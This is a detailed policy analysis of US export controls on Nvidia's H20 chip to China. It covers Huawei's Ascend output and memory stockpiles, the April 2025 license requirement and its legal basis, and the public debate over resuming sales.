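Software was a clearer weakness for Huawei. Nearly all AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much younger. CSIS cited a Financial Times report that even Huawei employees found the product "difficult and unstable to use". Huawei sent engineers to Baidu, Tencent and other large customers to help them move their programs from CUDA to CANN. Huawei's Ascend chips also overheated, according to Heim. Epoch AI reported that DeepSeek tried to train its next model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

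These problems hurt training more than inference, because a training run has to keep thousands of chips working together for weeks. Blablová and Rahman reported that ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei chips for inference and save their Nvidia chips for training. Huawei was therefore competing for inference, the work that best suited the H20. Patel and colleagues thought that the H20 had "much, much better software" but that the two chips were arguably in the same league.

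### Quantity: a low official estimate

In June 2025 the US Commerce Department said that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. Heim compared this with projected sales of a million H20s and concluded that Nvidia would sell China five times as many chips as Huawei could produce.

The official estimate of 200,000 was probably much too low. McGuire cites people familiar with Huawei's plans who expected 300,000 to 400,000. Patel and colleagues forecast 805,000 Ascends for 2025, including 653,000 910Cs, and called the official figure "significantly off the mark". In 2026, Epoch AI put the total at 800,000, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because it bases its Huawei figures on outside analysts' estimates. The Commerce Department may have left out chips built with foreign dies, but McGuire doesn't mention that it did.

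Counting chips is also misleading when they differ this much, so the table converts each total into an equivalent number of H100s, once by peak computing power and once by memory bandwidth. The conversion assumes that all the chips in the official estimate were 910Cs.

| | Chips | Equivalent H100s by computing power | Equivalent H100s by memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20s made in 2024 | 1,000,000 | 150,000 | 1,190,000 |
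| H20s ordered in early 2025 (IFP) | 1,330,000 | 200,000 | 1,590,000 |
| Huawei's 2025 output (Commerce Department) | 200,000 | 150,000 | 190,000 |
| Huawei's 2025 output (Patel and colleagues) | 805,000 | 550,000 | 700,000 |

Even at the official estimate, Huawei's output would have matched a million H20s in computing power, but with only a sixth of their memory bandwidth. At the higher estimate, it would have had nearly four times the computing power but still only about 60 percent of the bandwidth. So after the correction, Heim's conclusion still holds for memory bandwidth, the H20's selling point, but not for computing power. Huawei's weaker software would further reduce its chips' performance in practice.

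### Borrowed dies and hoarded memory

Huawei could not have made 800,000 chips in 2025 from Chinese parts alone. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had produced dies for companies that were secretly buying for Huawei, in violation of US export controls. CSIS's government sources put the number of dies at more than 2 million, and Patel and colleagues put it at more than 2.9 million. Two million would be enough for a million of Huawei's 910C chips, or about 750,000 if a quarter fail during packaging, as CSIS's industry sources reported. Patel and colleagues expected the Chinese manufacturer SMIC to have enough capacity to replace these dies by the end of 2025, which would leave memory as the main limit.

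On December 2, 2024, BIS announced a control on sales of advanced HBM to China, with full compliance required by December 31. Bloomberg had reported on the plan months earlier, so Chinese buyers had time to prepare. CSIS criticized the handling of the control for losing the element of surprise. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of HBM to China between the announcement and the deadline. They put China's total purchases at 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs.

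The US control cut off Huawei's supply of HBM, the component it most needed, but applied only to HBM sold separately. As IFP pointed out, it did not cover HBM already packaged with a processor, so Nvidia could still sell it to Huawei's customers inside the H20. Heim counts six stacks in each chip, so 1.33 million H20s would have contained about 8 million stacks, more than half the size of the Chinese stockpile. Buyers could not move this memory into a Huawei chip, but they could use it in the H20.

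Chinese trade negotiators seem to have seen the problem the same way. According to Patel and colleagues, they asked Washington to relax controls on HBM but did not ask for more access to TSMC or advanced chipmaking machines.

### Smuggled chips and rented computers

Smugglers offered better chips than the H20, but in smaller numbers. Blablová and Rahman thought tens of thousands of high-performance Nvidia chips had probably reached China illegally. CSIS cited reporting by The Information on eight smuggling networks that each claimed to have completed deals worth more than $100 million. That adds up to at least $800 million, a twentieth of the reported H20 orders, though there were surely other networks.

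Chinese companies could legally rent chips that they could not import. ByteDance rented Nvidia's newest generation, Blackwell, from American cloud companies, and data centers in Malaysia became a major source of capacity. Patel and colleagues saw two limits to renting as a replacement for chips in China: the United States could cut off access, and China would not let large amounts of its data leave the country. Rented chips were therefore more useful for training than for serving Chinese users. BIS's remote-access rule of November 2026 has since restricted the supply of chips for such data centers.

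### The comparison in 2026

Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's output to fall in 2026 if smuggling stopped. The foreign HBM would run out, and CXMT, China's largest memory maker, would produce only about 2 million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI instead estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025:

- 750,000 of the new Ascend 950PR, which doesn't use HBM
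- 430,000 910Cs, using the rest of the stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025
- 240,000 of the new Ascend 950DT, using Chinese HBM
- 80,000 more 950DTs, using smuggled HBM

The forecast for Chinese HBM was thus close to Epoch's later estimate, but the one for total output was far too low. Patel and colleagues had considered whether Huawei would switch to slower memory, but dismissed such memory as unsuitable for large-scale inference. But Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, where slow memory does little harm.

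| | H20 | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit computing power (trillion operations per second) | 296 | no native 8-bit floating point | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Memory size | 96 GB | 128 GB | 128 GB | 96 or 144 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 3.2 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s |

The 950PR has more computing power than the H20 but less memory bandwidth. An operator could in principle use the Huawei chip to read prompts and the H20 to write answers, so half of Huawei's output in 2026 complements the H20 more than it replaces it. The 950DT is the real substitute, with the same bandwidth as the H20 and over three times its computing power. Huawei scheduled it for the last quarter of 2026, about three years after the first reports of the H20.

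The 950DT is also scarce and expensive. *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, September 2026) cites a Reuters report that Huawei had raised the chip's indicated price to more than 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000. That is three times the price IFP gave for an H20 in 2025, though memory has become more expensive everywhere since then.

Epoch's figure for Chinese HBM may be too high. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) reported in late October that CXMT planned to begin limited production of HBM3E, the type used in Nvidia's H200, within two months. Only 20 to 30 percent of its chips were usable, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader. In tests, CXMT's chips performed more like the previous generation. A month later, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported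 that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source. If so, either Huawei will make fewer than 240,000 950DTs from Chinese memory this year, or it has an undisclosed supplier.

Some other estimates from 2025 have held up better than others. IFP thought Huawei's stockpiles would allow around a million 910Cs. Epoch's figures add up to about 1.04 million by the end of 2026, including some made with smuggled memory. McGuire's figure of 800,000 chips in 2025 was a deliberately aggressive assumption, but it is now Epoch's central estimate. His broader conclusion still holds, since Epoch puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's in computing power.

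The pessimism about Huawei's software was justified for training but too strong for inference. CSIS's sources said in March 2025 that DeepSeek expected to wait years for a viable alternative to Nvidia. Tom's Hardware reported that by 2026 DeepSeek's own infrastructure was running on Ascend chips. DeepSeek had also given Huawei, but not Nvidia, early access to its V4 model so that Huawei could prepare for it. Epoch still considers Huawei's CANN software years behind Nvidia's CUDA and notes that Chinese developers choose Nvidia when they can get it.

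The 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch counts have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, more than four times that of the H20s Chinese companies ordered in early 2025. But their combined memory bandwidth, calculated from the same product mix, equals that of about 1.15 million H100s, less than three-quarters of what the H20 order would have supplied.

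## How did the license requirement of April 2025 come about?

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China. Government staff had wanted such a restriction since before Donald Trump took office in January, and members of Congress from both parties had asked for one. It is less clear why the government acted that week, or why the White House had reportedly dropped the idea shortly before.

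### From a staff recommendation to letters from Congress

Biden administration staff recommended restricting the H20, but officials did not pursue the idea before leaving office, according to Bloomberg's *Trump officials discuss tighter curbs on Nvidia China sales*. Bloomberg did not say why. Senator Elizabeth Warren's Senate Banking Committee press release, *Warren Urges Commerce Department to Block AI Chip Exports to China* (2025), says that limits on the chips "were never finalized".

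DeepSeek's release of R1 on January 20 made the question urgent. Bloomberg reported that Trump officials were discussing H20 restrictions by the end of the month, but that a decision was probably a long way off because the new team had barely begun to hire. At his confirmation hearing on January 29, Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, complained that Nvidia's chips powered DeepSeek's model. "It's got to end," he said, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick Vows Stronger Curbs, Saying DeepSeek Isn’t ‘Above Board’* (2025).

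On the same day, John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the national security advisor to consider controlling the H20 and similar chips (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, followed on February 3 with a letter to Lutnick (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). One of their four requests was to "restrict the H20 and equivalent chips".

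DeepSeek was a weak example for restricting the H20, because the company reported training V3, the model that R1 builds on, on 2,048 H800s, which the United States had already blocked in 2023. The House letter said that DeepSeek had made "extensive use" of both chips. Warren and Hawley had a better argument for restricting the H20. They blamed the H800 for DeepSeek's training and argued that the H20 would help China deploy AI in its military and surveillance systems. Deployment is inference, which the H20 does much better than training.

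In March, the AI developer Anthropic made a similar case to the White House science office, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China*. The same month, IFP proposed adding memory bandwidth to the export thresholds.

### Two weeks in April

- **April 2:** Trump announces major new tariffs. The Information reports the large Chinese orders for H20s.
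- **April 4:** China responds to the tariffs by restricting exports of rare earth elements. Nvidia's Jensen Huang attends a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, where a seat costs $1 million.
- **April 9:** National Public Radio (NPR) reports that the White House has put its plan for H20 restrictions on hold. The government tells Nvidia that the H20 needs a license.
- **April 11:** The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) urges the Commerce Department to restrict the H20.
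- **April 14:** The government tells Nvidia that the requirement will last "for the indefinite future". Nvidia announces plans to build up to $500 billion worth of AI servers in the United States over four years. Warren protests against the reported pause.
- **April 15:** IFP publishes a brief calling for an immediate halt to shipments. Nvidia discloses the license requirement, and the Commerce Department confirms it.

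Two sources told NPR that officials had prepared the controls for months and could have imposed them that week (Feng and Allyn, 2025, *Trump administration backs off Nvidia’s ‘H20’ chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner*). According to one source, the White House changed course after Nvidia promised to invest in American AI data centers.

This is hard to reconcile with what the government told Nvidia on the same day. The White House may have changed its mind again within days, or it may have shelved a published rule while BIS sent a private notice. The sources may also have been wrong or out of date. No public document shows which explanation is right, but if Huang won a reprieve, it was very short.

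Nvidia did not disclose the notice for six days, so during that time Warren, ARI and IFP were all asking the government for something it had already done.

### What the government told Nvidia

Neither BIS nor Nvidia published the notice, so its terms are known from Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* (2025) concluded that BIS appeared to have used "is informed" letters, one to Nvidia and one to AMD.

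Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs* (2025) quotes the filing. The requirement applied to the H20 and any other circuit "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". It covered exports to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and to the other countries in group D:5, which are under a US arms embargo. According to Miller & Chevalier, it also covered companies with headquarters or a parent company in those countries. The stated reason was the risk that the chips might be used in, or diverted to, a supercomputer in China.

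The notice therefore covered memory bandwidth, which was not part of the 2023 thresholds. It also set a new limit that designers could stay under. Read literally, the notice would not cover a chip whose memory and links were both slightly slower than the H20's, unless "combination thereof" means some joint score that Nvidia did not explain in its filing.

The reason given for the license requirement does not fit its terms well. The Reuters report *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* (Nellis and Freifeld) explained that fast connections to memory and to other chips could make the H20 useful in a supercomputer. That is reasonable engineering, but the legal definition of a supercomputer mentions neither kind of connection. BIS was probably worried about inference, as Congress was, and used the supercomputer rule because it was the authority available.

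### The legal argument, step by step

That authority is section 744.23 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*. It is an end-use control, so the H20's low TPP did not exempt the chip. IFP's brief of April 15 publicly explained how the section might cover the H20. Three conditions have to be met for it to apply.

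**The chip must be on the rule's list.** The list includes entry 3A991, which covers chips that perform at least 8 trillion operations per second or exchange at least 150 GB/s with other chips. The H20 far exceeds both figures.

**The destination must be Macau or a country in group D:5.** China is in this group.

**The chip must be for a "supercomputer".** BIS defines a supercomputer as a computing system with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops in double precision (64-bit numbers) or 200 petaflops in single precision (32-bit numbers), within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second, or 1,000 teraflops.

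IFP took the H20's 32-bit speed as 74 teraflops, so reaching 200,000 teraflops would take 2,703 chips. The buyers of 1.33 million H20s would have to split them among at least 494 clusters to keep each one below that number. IFP thought this very unlikely, because developers generally prefer large clusters. It also estimated that 2,703 chips would fit into about 15,300 cubic feet, including the aisles, if each rack held four servers of eight chips.

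The 74 teraflops are for TF32, a format in which Nvidia's chips round 32-bit numbers to 19 bits before multiplying them. In ordinary single precision the H20 manages only 44 teraflops. The definition says "single-precision (32-bit)" and does not mention TF32, so 44 seems the more natural reading. It changes the results considerably:

| | 74 teraflops per chip | 44 teraflops per chip |
|---|---|---|
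| H20s needed to reach 200 petaflops | 2,703 | 4,546 |
| Clusters needed to keep 1.33 million H20s under the limit | 494 | 294 |
| Space for a cluster at the limit, four servers per rack | 15,300 cubic feet | 25,400 cubic feet |
| Space for a cluster at the limit, two servers per rack | 30,000 cubic feet | 50,600 cubic feet |

Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, used the higher limit in a July 18 letter to Lutnick. He cited IFP's brief but put the threshold at roughly 4,550 H20s.

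Building 294 clusters is hardly more plausible than building 494, so this change doesn't undermine IFP's argument from the size of the orders. The space limit is a bigger problem for that argument because, as IFP noted, a rack might hold fewer than four servers in practice. With two servers per rack and 44 teraflops per chip, 41,600 cubic feet would hold only about 3,700 H20s, or 164 petaflops. A data center laid out this way would never count as a supercomputer, however many chips it contained.

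It is also unclear whether a building full of inference servers is one system. BIS defines a system as a combination of items that "operate together to perform a function", and notes that a supercomputer typically has thousands of closely coupled cores. A training cluster fits this description well. But Ant Group used only 16 H20s to run decode for each copy of DeepSeek-R1, and a thousand such groups answering different users need not be closely coupled. IFP wanted to stop the H20 because of inference, but its main example of why companies build large clusters was training.

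Tom's Hardware also objected that the H20 is barely suitable for traditional supercomputing, which needs 64-bit precision. This is true but makes no legal difference, because a system has to reach only one of the two limits.

BIS could require a license without resolving any of this. Paragraph (a) of the rule requires a license when the exporter has "knowledge" of the forbidden use, which can include awareness that the use is highly probable. Paragraph (b) lets BIS impose a license requirement itself when it sees an "unacceptable risk" of that use. The number of chips in a cluster therefore mattered for whether Nvidia's earlier sales had been legal, but much less for whether BIS could stop new ones. After Nvidia's disclosure, which mentioned only a risk, IFP added a note saying the government had found that H20 exports violated the supercomputer rule.

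The notice may still have stretched paragraph (b), which allows BIS to require a license for "a specific export" to "a certain end-user". These words fit a letter about one suspicious customer better than a requirement covering every buyer in China.

### Had Tencent already built one?

IFP supported its case with an example in the summary of its brief. It stated as fact that Tencent had put H20s into a data center where it trained a large model, and judged that this probably broke the rule. Nellis and Freifeld quoted this passage on the day Nvidia disclosed the license requirement.

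The body of the brief is more cautious and says that Tencent "may have used" H20s to train the model, Hunyuan-Large. IFP cited a page in Tencent's code repository that mentions H20s, but acknowledged that the instructions there cover only fine-tuning, a short stage of extra training after the main run. It also cited an independent analysis in support. Tencent had not disclosed how long the training took.

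IFP therefore used the reported amount of computation, 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, to calculate that a cluster under the limit would have needed four to nine months. DeepSeek had trained a model of similar size in less than two months, so IFP inferred that Tencent probably had a larger cluster.

The result depends on the same choice between 74 and 44 teraflops. At the H20's 16-bit speed of 148 teraflops, 2,703 chips would take 113 days if they ran at 90 percent of their peak and 253 days at 40 percent, which roughly matches IFP's four to nine months. With 4,545 chips, the most allowed if each is counted at 44 teraflops, the range falls to 67 to 151 days. A footnote in the brief gives these same figures, so IFP seems to have used one limit in the text and the other in the footnote.

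The inference is weak at 67 to 151 days. A 90 percent rate is unrealistic, but a legal cluster is still possible even at five months. Tencent could also have used other chips for part of the work. Moolenaar's July letter used the higher limit and still concluded that the project "almost certainly" needed a cluster above it.

IFP's claim that DeepSeek's V3 cluster probably broke the rule has the same problem. The H800 has the same computing power as the H100, which reaches 67 teraflops in ordinary single precision, so 2,048 H800s reach 137 petaflops, well below the limit. In TF32 they reach about 1,000 petaflops.

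### Why did the government act in April?

The two documents with the most detailed arguments, from ARI and IFP, appeared after April 9, so they could not have prompted the original notice. ARI's letter could at most have influenced the decision to make the requirement indefinite.

The technical case for the requirement predated R1. Biden's staff had already made a recommendation by then, and Feng and Allyn's sources described months of preparation under Trump. The terms of the notice also suggest that its drafters understood the chip, since the notice targeted memory and link speed, the two features that Nvidia had not cut. But the technical case had been available for more than a year without leading to a decision, so it doesn't explain the timing.

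Bipartisan requests from Congress gave the new administration a reason to look at the issue. But the letters that could have influenced the decision date from January and February, and there is no evidence that they determined the timing of the April requirement either.

The rush of orders explains the timing better. Every week of delay let more chips reach China, and Miller & Chevalier thought BIS probably chose a letter to prevent stockpiling while it worked on a broader policy. BIS was also short-staffed, and a letter takes less work than a rule. Feng and Allyn reported that staff losses, including the departure of the government's most senior export control expert, had slowed work on the H20.

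The trade war was escalating at the same time. Trump's tariff announcement was a week old, as Bangkok Post's *Nvidia expects $5.5 bn hit as US targets chips sent to China* noted, and China's rare earth restrictions were five days old. Two of Feng and Allyn's sources said that, until the dinner, people had assumed the trade war would soon extend to the H20. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) openly recommended making the chip part of the trade war, writing that limits on it would give the administration "additional leverage". Citing IFP, the group also wrote that the H20 was "significantly more powerful" than the H100 for inference. IFP's own figure for the difference was 20 percent, which is doubtful.

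Officials later appeared to contradict each other about the reasons for the control. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in June that his agency based its controls on national security and foreign policy. In July, after the government had reversed course, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 control "a negotiating chip" that the United States had used in trade talks in Geneva and London. In a letter of July 27, Krishnamoorthi of the House Select Committee on the CCP and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued that the statements could not both be true.

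Both accounts could be true if officials imposed the control for security reasons and later found a use for it in the talks. Each man also had a reason to describe it as he did. Kessler was defending a power that Congress had granted for security and foreign policy, while Bessent was defending a reversal that looked like a concession. A confidential letter is an odd way to put pressure on China, since the Chinese government could not respond to a measure it had not heard of, but officials may have assumed that Nvidia would soon have to disclose it.

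Most likely, BIS staff had a measure ready for technical reasons, the orders made it urgent, and the trade war made the White House more willing to approve it. The evidence for the staff work is fairly good, but the role of the trade war is mostly a guess from the dates. The public record does not show who made the final decision, whether Trump took part, or whether BIS wrote an assessment of the supercomputer risk.

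### What it cost Nvidia and AMD

Nvidia first expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for H20 stock it could no longer sell and supplies it had agreed to buy. It booked $4.5 billion for the quarter that ended on April 27 (Nvidia, 2025). The charge lowered its adjusted gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, from 71.3 to 61.0 percent. AMD expected a charge of up to about $800 million for its MI308 chip.

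Nvidia also lost sales, which these charges do not include. In the quarter when the notice arrived, it had already sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the following quarter. These amounts add up to about $15.1 billion, close to the $16 billion in orders that The Information had reported. If these were largely the same orders, the government stopped about 70 percent of them by value.

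On the *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Nvidia complained that the government had allowed no grace period for selling its inventory, although the previous administration had approved H20 sales. "Approved" overstates that administration's role, since the H20 was below the 2023 thresholds and needed no approval. Nvidia also said that the H20 had no market outside China. This was nearly true, but Fortune (2025) reported that sales of H20 inventory elsewhere brought a benefit of $180 million in the next quarter.

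### What a private letter gains and loses

A letter let BIS act within a day, without having to draft a general rule, publish it in the Federal Register or give companies time to adjust. Under section 744.23, an official can even give notice orally and follow it with a written notice within two working days. By contrast, Chinese buyers had months to stockpile HBM before the December 2024 control took effect.

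A letter was less permanent than a public rule would have been. It did not change the published thresholds, so the H20 still fell below them, and another company could sell a similar chip until BIS wrote to it too. BIS also published no explanation that it would have to address in a later decision. IFP had seen this weakness and wanted BIS to follow the letter with a public rule that either covered all data-center chips packaged with controlled HBM or limited memory bandwidth. Miller & Chevalier expected a broader rewrite of the rules.

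Without such a rule, the government could resume sales by granting licenses. Section 744.23 sets a presumption of denial for Chinese buyers, but BIS decides case by case when a foreign product outside the rule "performs the same function". An official who believed that Huawei's chips could replace the H20 could therefore have argued for approving sales under the same rule BIS had used to stop them.

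## What was the case for selling the H20, and how was it answered?

Much of the public argument over the H20 took place in July and August 2025, after the US government said it would let sales resume. The two sides disagreed about facts, forecasts and aims. Hardware analysis can settle the factual questions, such as how well the chip runs models and how many chips Huawei can make. The forecasts were about what Chinese companies and the Chinese government would do. The main disagreement about aims was whether the United States wanted only to keep China from training the most advanced ("frontier") models, or to limit all of China's large-scale use of AI.

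### A chip for deployment, not training

The most careful argument for sales came from a writer who did not endorse it. Anton Leicht, in *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, reconstructed the reasoning that a US government might follow:

1. Since 2022, the United States has used chip controls to slow China's development of frontier models, not its economy. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, gave this assurance in Beijing in 2024.
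2. The H20 is good at running and refining existing models, but a country that could import only H20s could not build a competitive frontier model.
3. China plans to use AI throughout its economy, so limiting its inference means limiting its growth.
4. A ban would therefore signal that the United States had widened its aim. Beijing might respond drastically, for example with sabotage, more controls on raw materials or an earlier move against Taiwan. A government that thinks it is winning has little reason to take that risk.

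The first step is doubtful, because BIS's 2023 rule had already named China's deployment of advanced models as a concern.

Lennart Heim of RAND largely accepted the second step. On ChinaTalk in August, he said that the H20 was not an amazing training chip and that the controls were still achieving their aim for training. But he objected that the line between training and deployment keeps moving. He thought reasoning models and synthetic training data had made the H20 more important since Nvidia designed it. Leicht acknowledged that the line was shifting but thought the basic distinction still held.

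The second step also holds better for a single chip than for a million. The H20s ordered in early 2025 had roughly the same combined computing power as the Colossus cluster, though a developer would struggle to use so many weak chips in one training run. H20s can also help indirectly, by running inference so that better chips are free for training. Some people therefore want to limit China's total computing power, whatever the chips are for. Leicht didn't dispute the engineering, but replied that Beijing would see such a limit as an attack on its economy.

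Opponents worried about China's military saw deployment as the main danger. Twenty former officials and policy experts, including former deputy national security advisor Matt Pottinger, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on July 28. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), they said they fully expected China's military to use H20s, and predicted that inference chips would support autonomous weapons, surveillance and battlefield decisions. They cited a US official's statement that DeepSeek had helped China's military. ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, mentioned a report that part of the military had sought H20s in a public tender. Heim added that knowing a chip's location would not help much, because the military could use a Tencent data center remotely.

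This makes military use likely but does not show how much the H20 would add, since the military could also use chips already in China. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, asked for an estimate of that added contribution in his July 18 letter to Lutnick.

Heim suggested renting computing power to Chinese companies instead of selling them chips. American companies would still earn money, and Washington could cut off a customer later. Leicht liked the idea but doubted it would reassure Beijing, which would not want its economy to depend on foreign data centers that the United States could switch off.

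The fourth step is a forecast, and the three-month ban barely tested it. China imposed its rare earth restrictions before the ban, and any later Chinese reaction is hard to separate from the rest of the trade war.

### Keeping China on Nvidia's software

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued that a computing platform improves as more people use it, because developers write for the platform with the most users and their programs attract more buyers. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls, AI Factories* (2025), he said that it made no sense for American companies to stay out of a market with half the world's developers. He argued that if Chinese companies built their own platform without American competition, it would spread around the world.

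Huang used the figure of half loosely. He also said in the interview that half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese, and that many of them work at American companies. Nine days later, on Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), he said that half of the world's AI researchers were based in China.

Officials took up the argument in July. Lutnick wanted to sell China enough "that their developers get addicted to the American technology stack" (Rabello, *Lutnick*, 2025). White House AI adviser David Sacks said that sales would make it harder for Huawei to win more of the global market (Bloomberg Law, *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs*, 2025).

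The case for selling the H20 included two claims, one about Huawei's sales and one about software. The first was weak in 2025, because H20s take customers from Huawei only if Huawei is left with chips it can't sell. Moolenaar thought a ban was unlikely to shift much demand to Chinese suppliers, since they could not produce on Nvidia's scale. Heim said that if he ran the Chinese government, he would make sure Huawei sold every chip it could make and fill the remaining demand with Nvidia's. H20 sales might even help Huawei abroad. Leicht, who had reconstructed the case for selling, considered it a weighty objection that every H20 in China could free a comparable Huawei chip for export.

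The claim about software is stronger. Heim agreed that Huawei's software stays worse if fewer people use it. Leicht thought that H20 sales could delay close integration between Chinese chips and models by a few years, and that the delay might be worth more to the United States than the extra inference was to China.

Heim gave three reasons to expect little lasting effect:

- China considers a domestic chip industry essential and will build one anyway.
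- Smartphone chips drive much of the progress in manufacturing, so Chinese factories will improve even if Huawei sells fewer AI chips.
- Moving from Nvidia's software to another platform is painful, but a company pays the cost only once. Google made such a move when it adopted its own chips.

He compared Nvidia with Volkswagen, which made a lot of money in China but did not stop the rise of the Chinese carmaker BYD.

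*Back to the Future*, a July 2025 paper from Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China, argues that if Washington allows better Nvidia chips whenever Huawei catches up, Chinese companies have a reason to support Huawei even if they prefer Nvidia, because Huawei's progress would get them better American chips. They also had reason to fear another ban. Huawei was reportedly working on software to run CUDA-based models on its own chips, which would make switching from Nvidia easier.

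Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, was less sure how Chinese companies would act. On ChinaTalk, he asked whether an Alibaba executive who had to build a good data center would buy Huawei's chips and then barely use them. He called this an empirical question with little hard data.

Huang's market share figures don't settle whether to sell the H20. In May 2025 he said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent in four years and that the rest was Chinese technology (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Schneider objected that Nvidia had never published the underlying numbers and that the market might have shrunk. If Nvidia sold 95 chips and its rivals 5, and Nvidia's sales then fell to 5, its share would drop to 50 percent without its rivals selling any more chips. By October, Huang put the share at zero (Ma, 2025).

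The forecast of addiction was soon in doubt. Bloomberg Government's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025) reports that in December 2025, after Trump had decided to allow sales of the more powerful H200, Sacks said the Chinese were "rejecting our chips" and was unsure whether the strategy would work. He was relying on a news article he had seen that day, so his remark is better evidence of his own doubts than of what Chinese buyers wanted.

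### "An old chip that China already has"

In July, Sacks called the H20 a "deprecated chip" (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*), and Lutnick called it Nvidia's fourth best. On August 11, Trump called it obsolete and said it was "an old chip that China already has" under a different name. He added that China might instead have "a combination of two" chips that would make up for it.

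Moolenaar replied that the H20 should be compared with the chips China could make in large numbers, not with other American chips. This is a better test, because even an old chip helps Chinese companies if it is better than what they can buy at home.

Hardware analysis can settle most of this dispute, and it shows that both sides exaggerated:

| Claim | What the specifications and measurements show |
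|---|---|
| The H20 is obsolete (Trump) | True for training, where it has 15 percent of the H100's computing power. Wrong for inference, where its memory is faster than the H100's. |
| China already has an equivalent (Trump) | Close for a single chip. Huawei's 910C has five times the computing power and 80 percent of the memory bandwidth, but worse software. Wrong for quantity. |
| The H20 "significantly outperforms" any Chinese chip (Moolenaar) | True for memory bandwidth, by 25 percent. Wrong for computing power. |
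| The H20 outperforms the H100 at inference (the 20 signatories) | True for a single user when memory is the only limit. In the closest comparison for a large service, it produced about a third as much. |

Trump's "combination of two" is correct on paper, since two 910Cs have 60 percent more memory bandwidth than one H20. But using them in pairs would double the number of chips Huawei had to make. Even on the higher estimate, Huawei's total output for 2025 had only about 44 percent of the memory bandwidth of the H20s that Chinese companies had ordered. The Commerce Department's own estimate of Huawei's output was much lower, which made it even harder for the administration to claim that China did not need the H20.

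Heim also rejected the description of the H20 as "fourth best". He thought it better suited the B30 or B40, a weaker chip that Nvidia was reportedly planning. Citing a press report, he said a chip would need less than 1.4 TB/s of memory bandwidth, about a third of the H20's, to avoid the new license requirement. Selling a weaker chip was therefore an alternative to both selling the H20 and selling nothing.

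Lutnick and Moolenaar proposed similar rules. Lutnick wanted to stay one step ahead of what China could build, so that Chinese companies would keep buying American chips. Moolenaar wanted a floating limit set slightly above the best current Chinese chips. They disagreed about whether the H20 was slightly or far better than China's best chips. That is partly a question of fact and partly a question of how to weigh memory against computing power, which depends on whether the aim is to limit inference or training.

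### Money for Nvidia

Another argument was that profits from China pay for research that keeps American chips ahead. Huang made this argument in the May interview and also cited jobs, taxes and the trade deficit. He said the ban had cost Nvidia $15 billion in sales and the government perhaps $3 billion in taxes, and that the Chinese market was worth about $50 billion a year.

The tax figure looks high because it is 20 percent of the lost sales, and the 21 percent federal corporate tax applies to profits. For the figure to be right, the chips would have had to cost almost nothing to make. On the earnings call, Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, described the $50 billion as the size the whole Chinese market for AI chips would reach. Nvidia's own revenue from Chinese customers in its previous fiscal year was $17 billion.

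Schneider answered that Nvidia, then worth about $4 trillion, would be "just fine" without another $10 billion in sales and could keep improving its chips. He contrasted Nvidia with Intel, which he said had earned 35 percent of its revenue from processors sold to China.

Nvidia's later results support him. The company dropped China from its sales forecast in August 2025, Fortune reported, but its revenue in the quarter that ended on April 26, 2026 was $81.6 billion, 85 percent higher than a year earlier (Bowman, 2026, *Nvidia’s key role in biggest-ever infrastructure expansion*). At that rate, the company takes in $15 billion in less than two and a half weeks. A full $50 billion a year would have been more significant, at about 15 percent of its revenue, but H20s alone were never likely to bring in that much.

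Nvidia also does not seem to have been short of money for research. In the quarter when the government imposed the license requirement, the company returned a record $14.3 billion to shareholders, nearly as much as Huang said it had lost in sales. A year later it authorized another $80 billion of share buybacks.

Miller pointed out that selling AI chips to China helps Nvidia but hurts American AI companies by strengthening their Chinese competitors. Nvidia's revenue is therefore a poor measure of the benefit to American AI as a whole.

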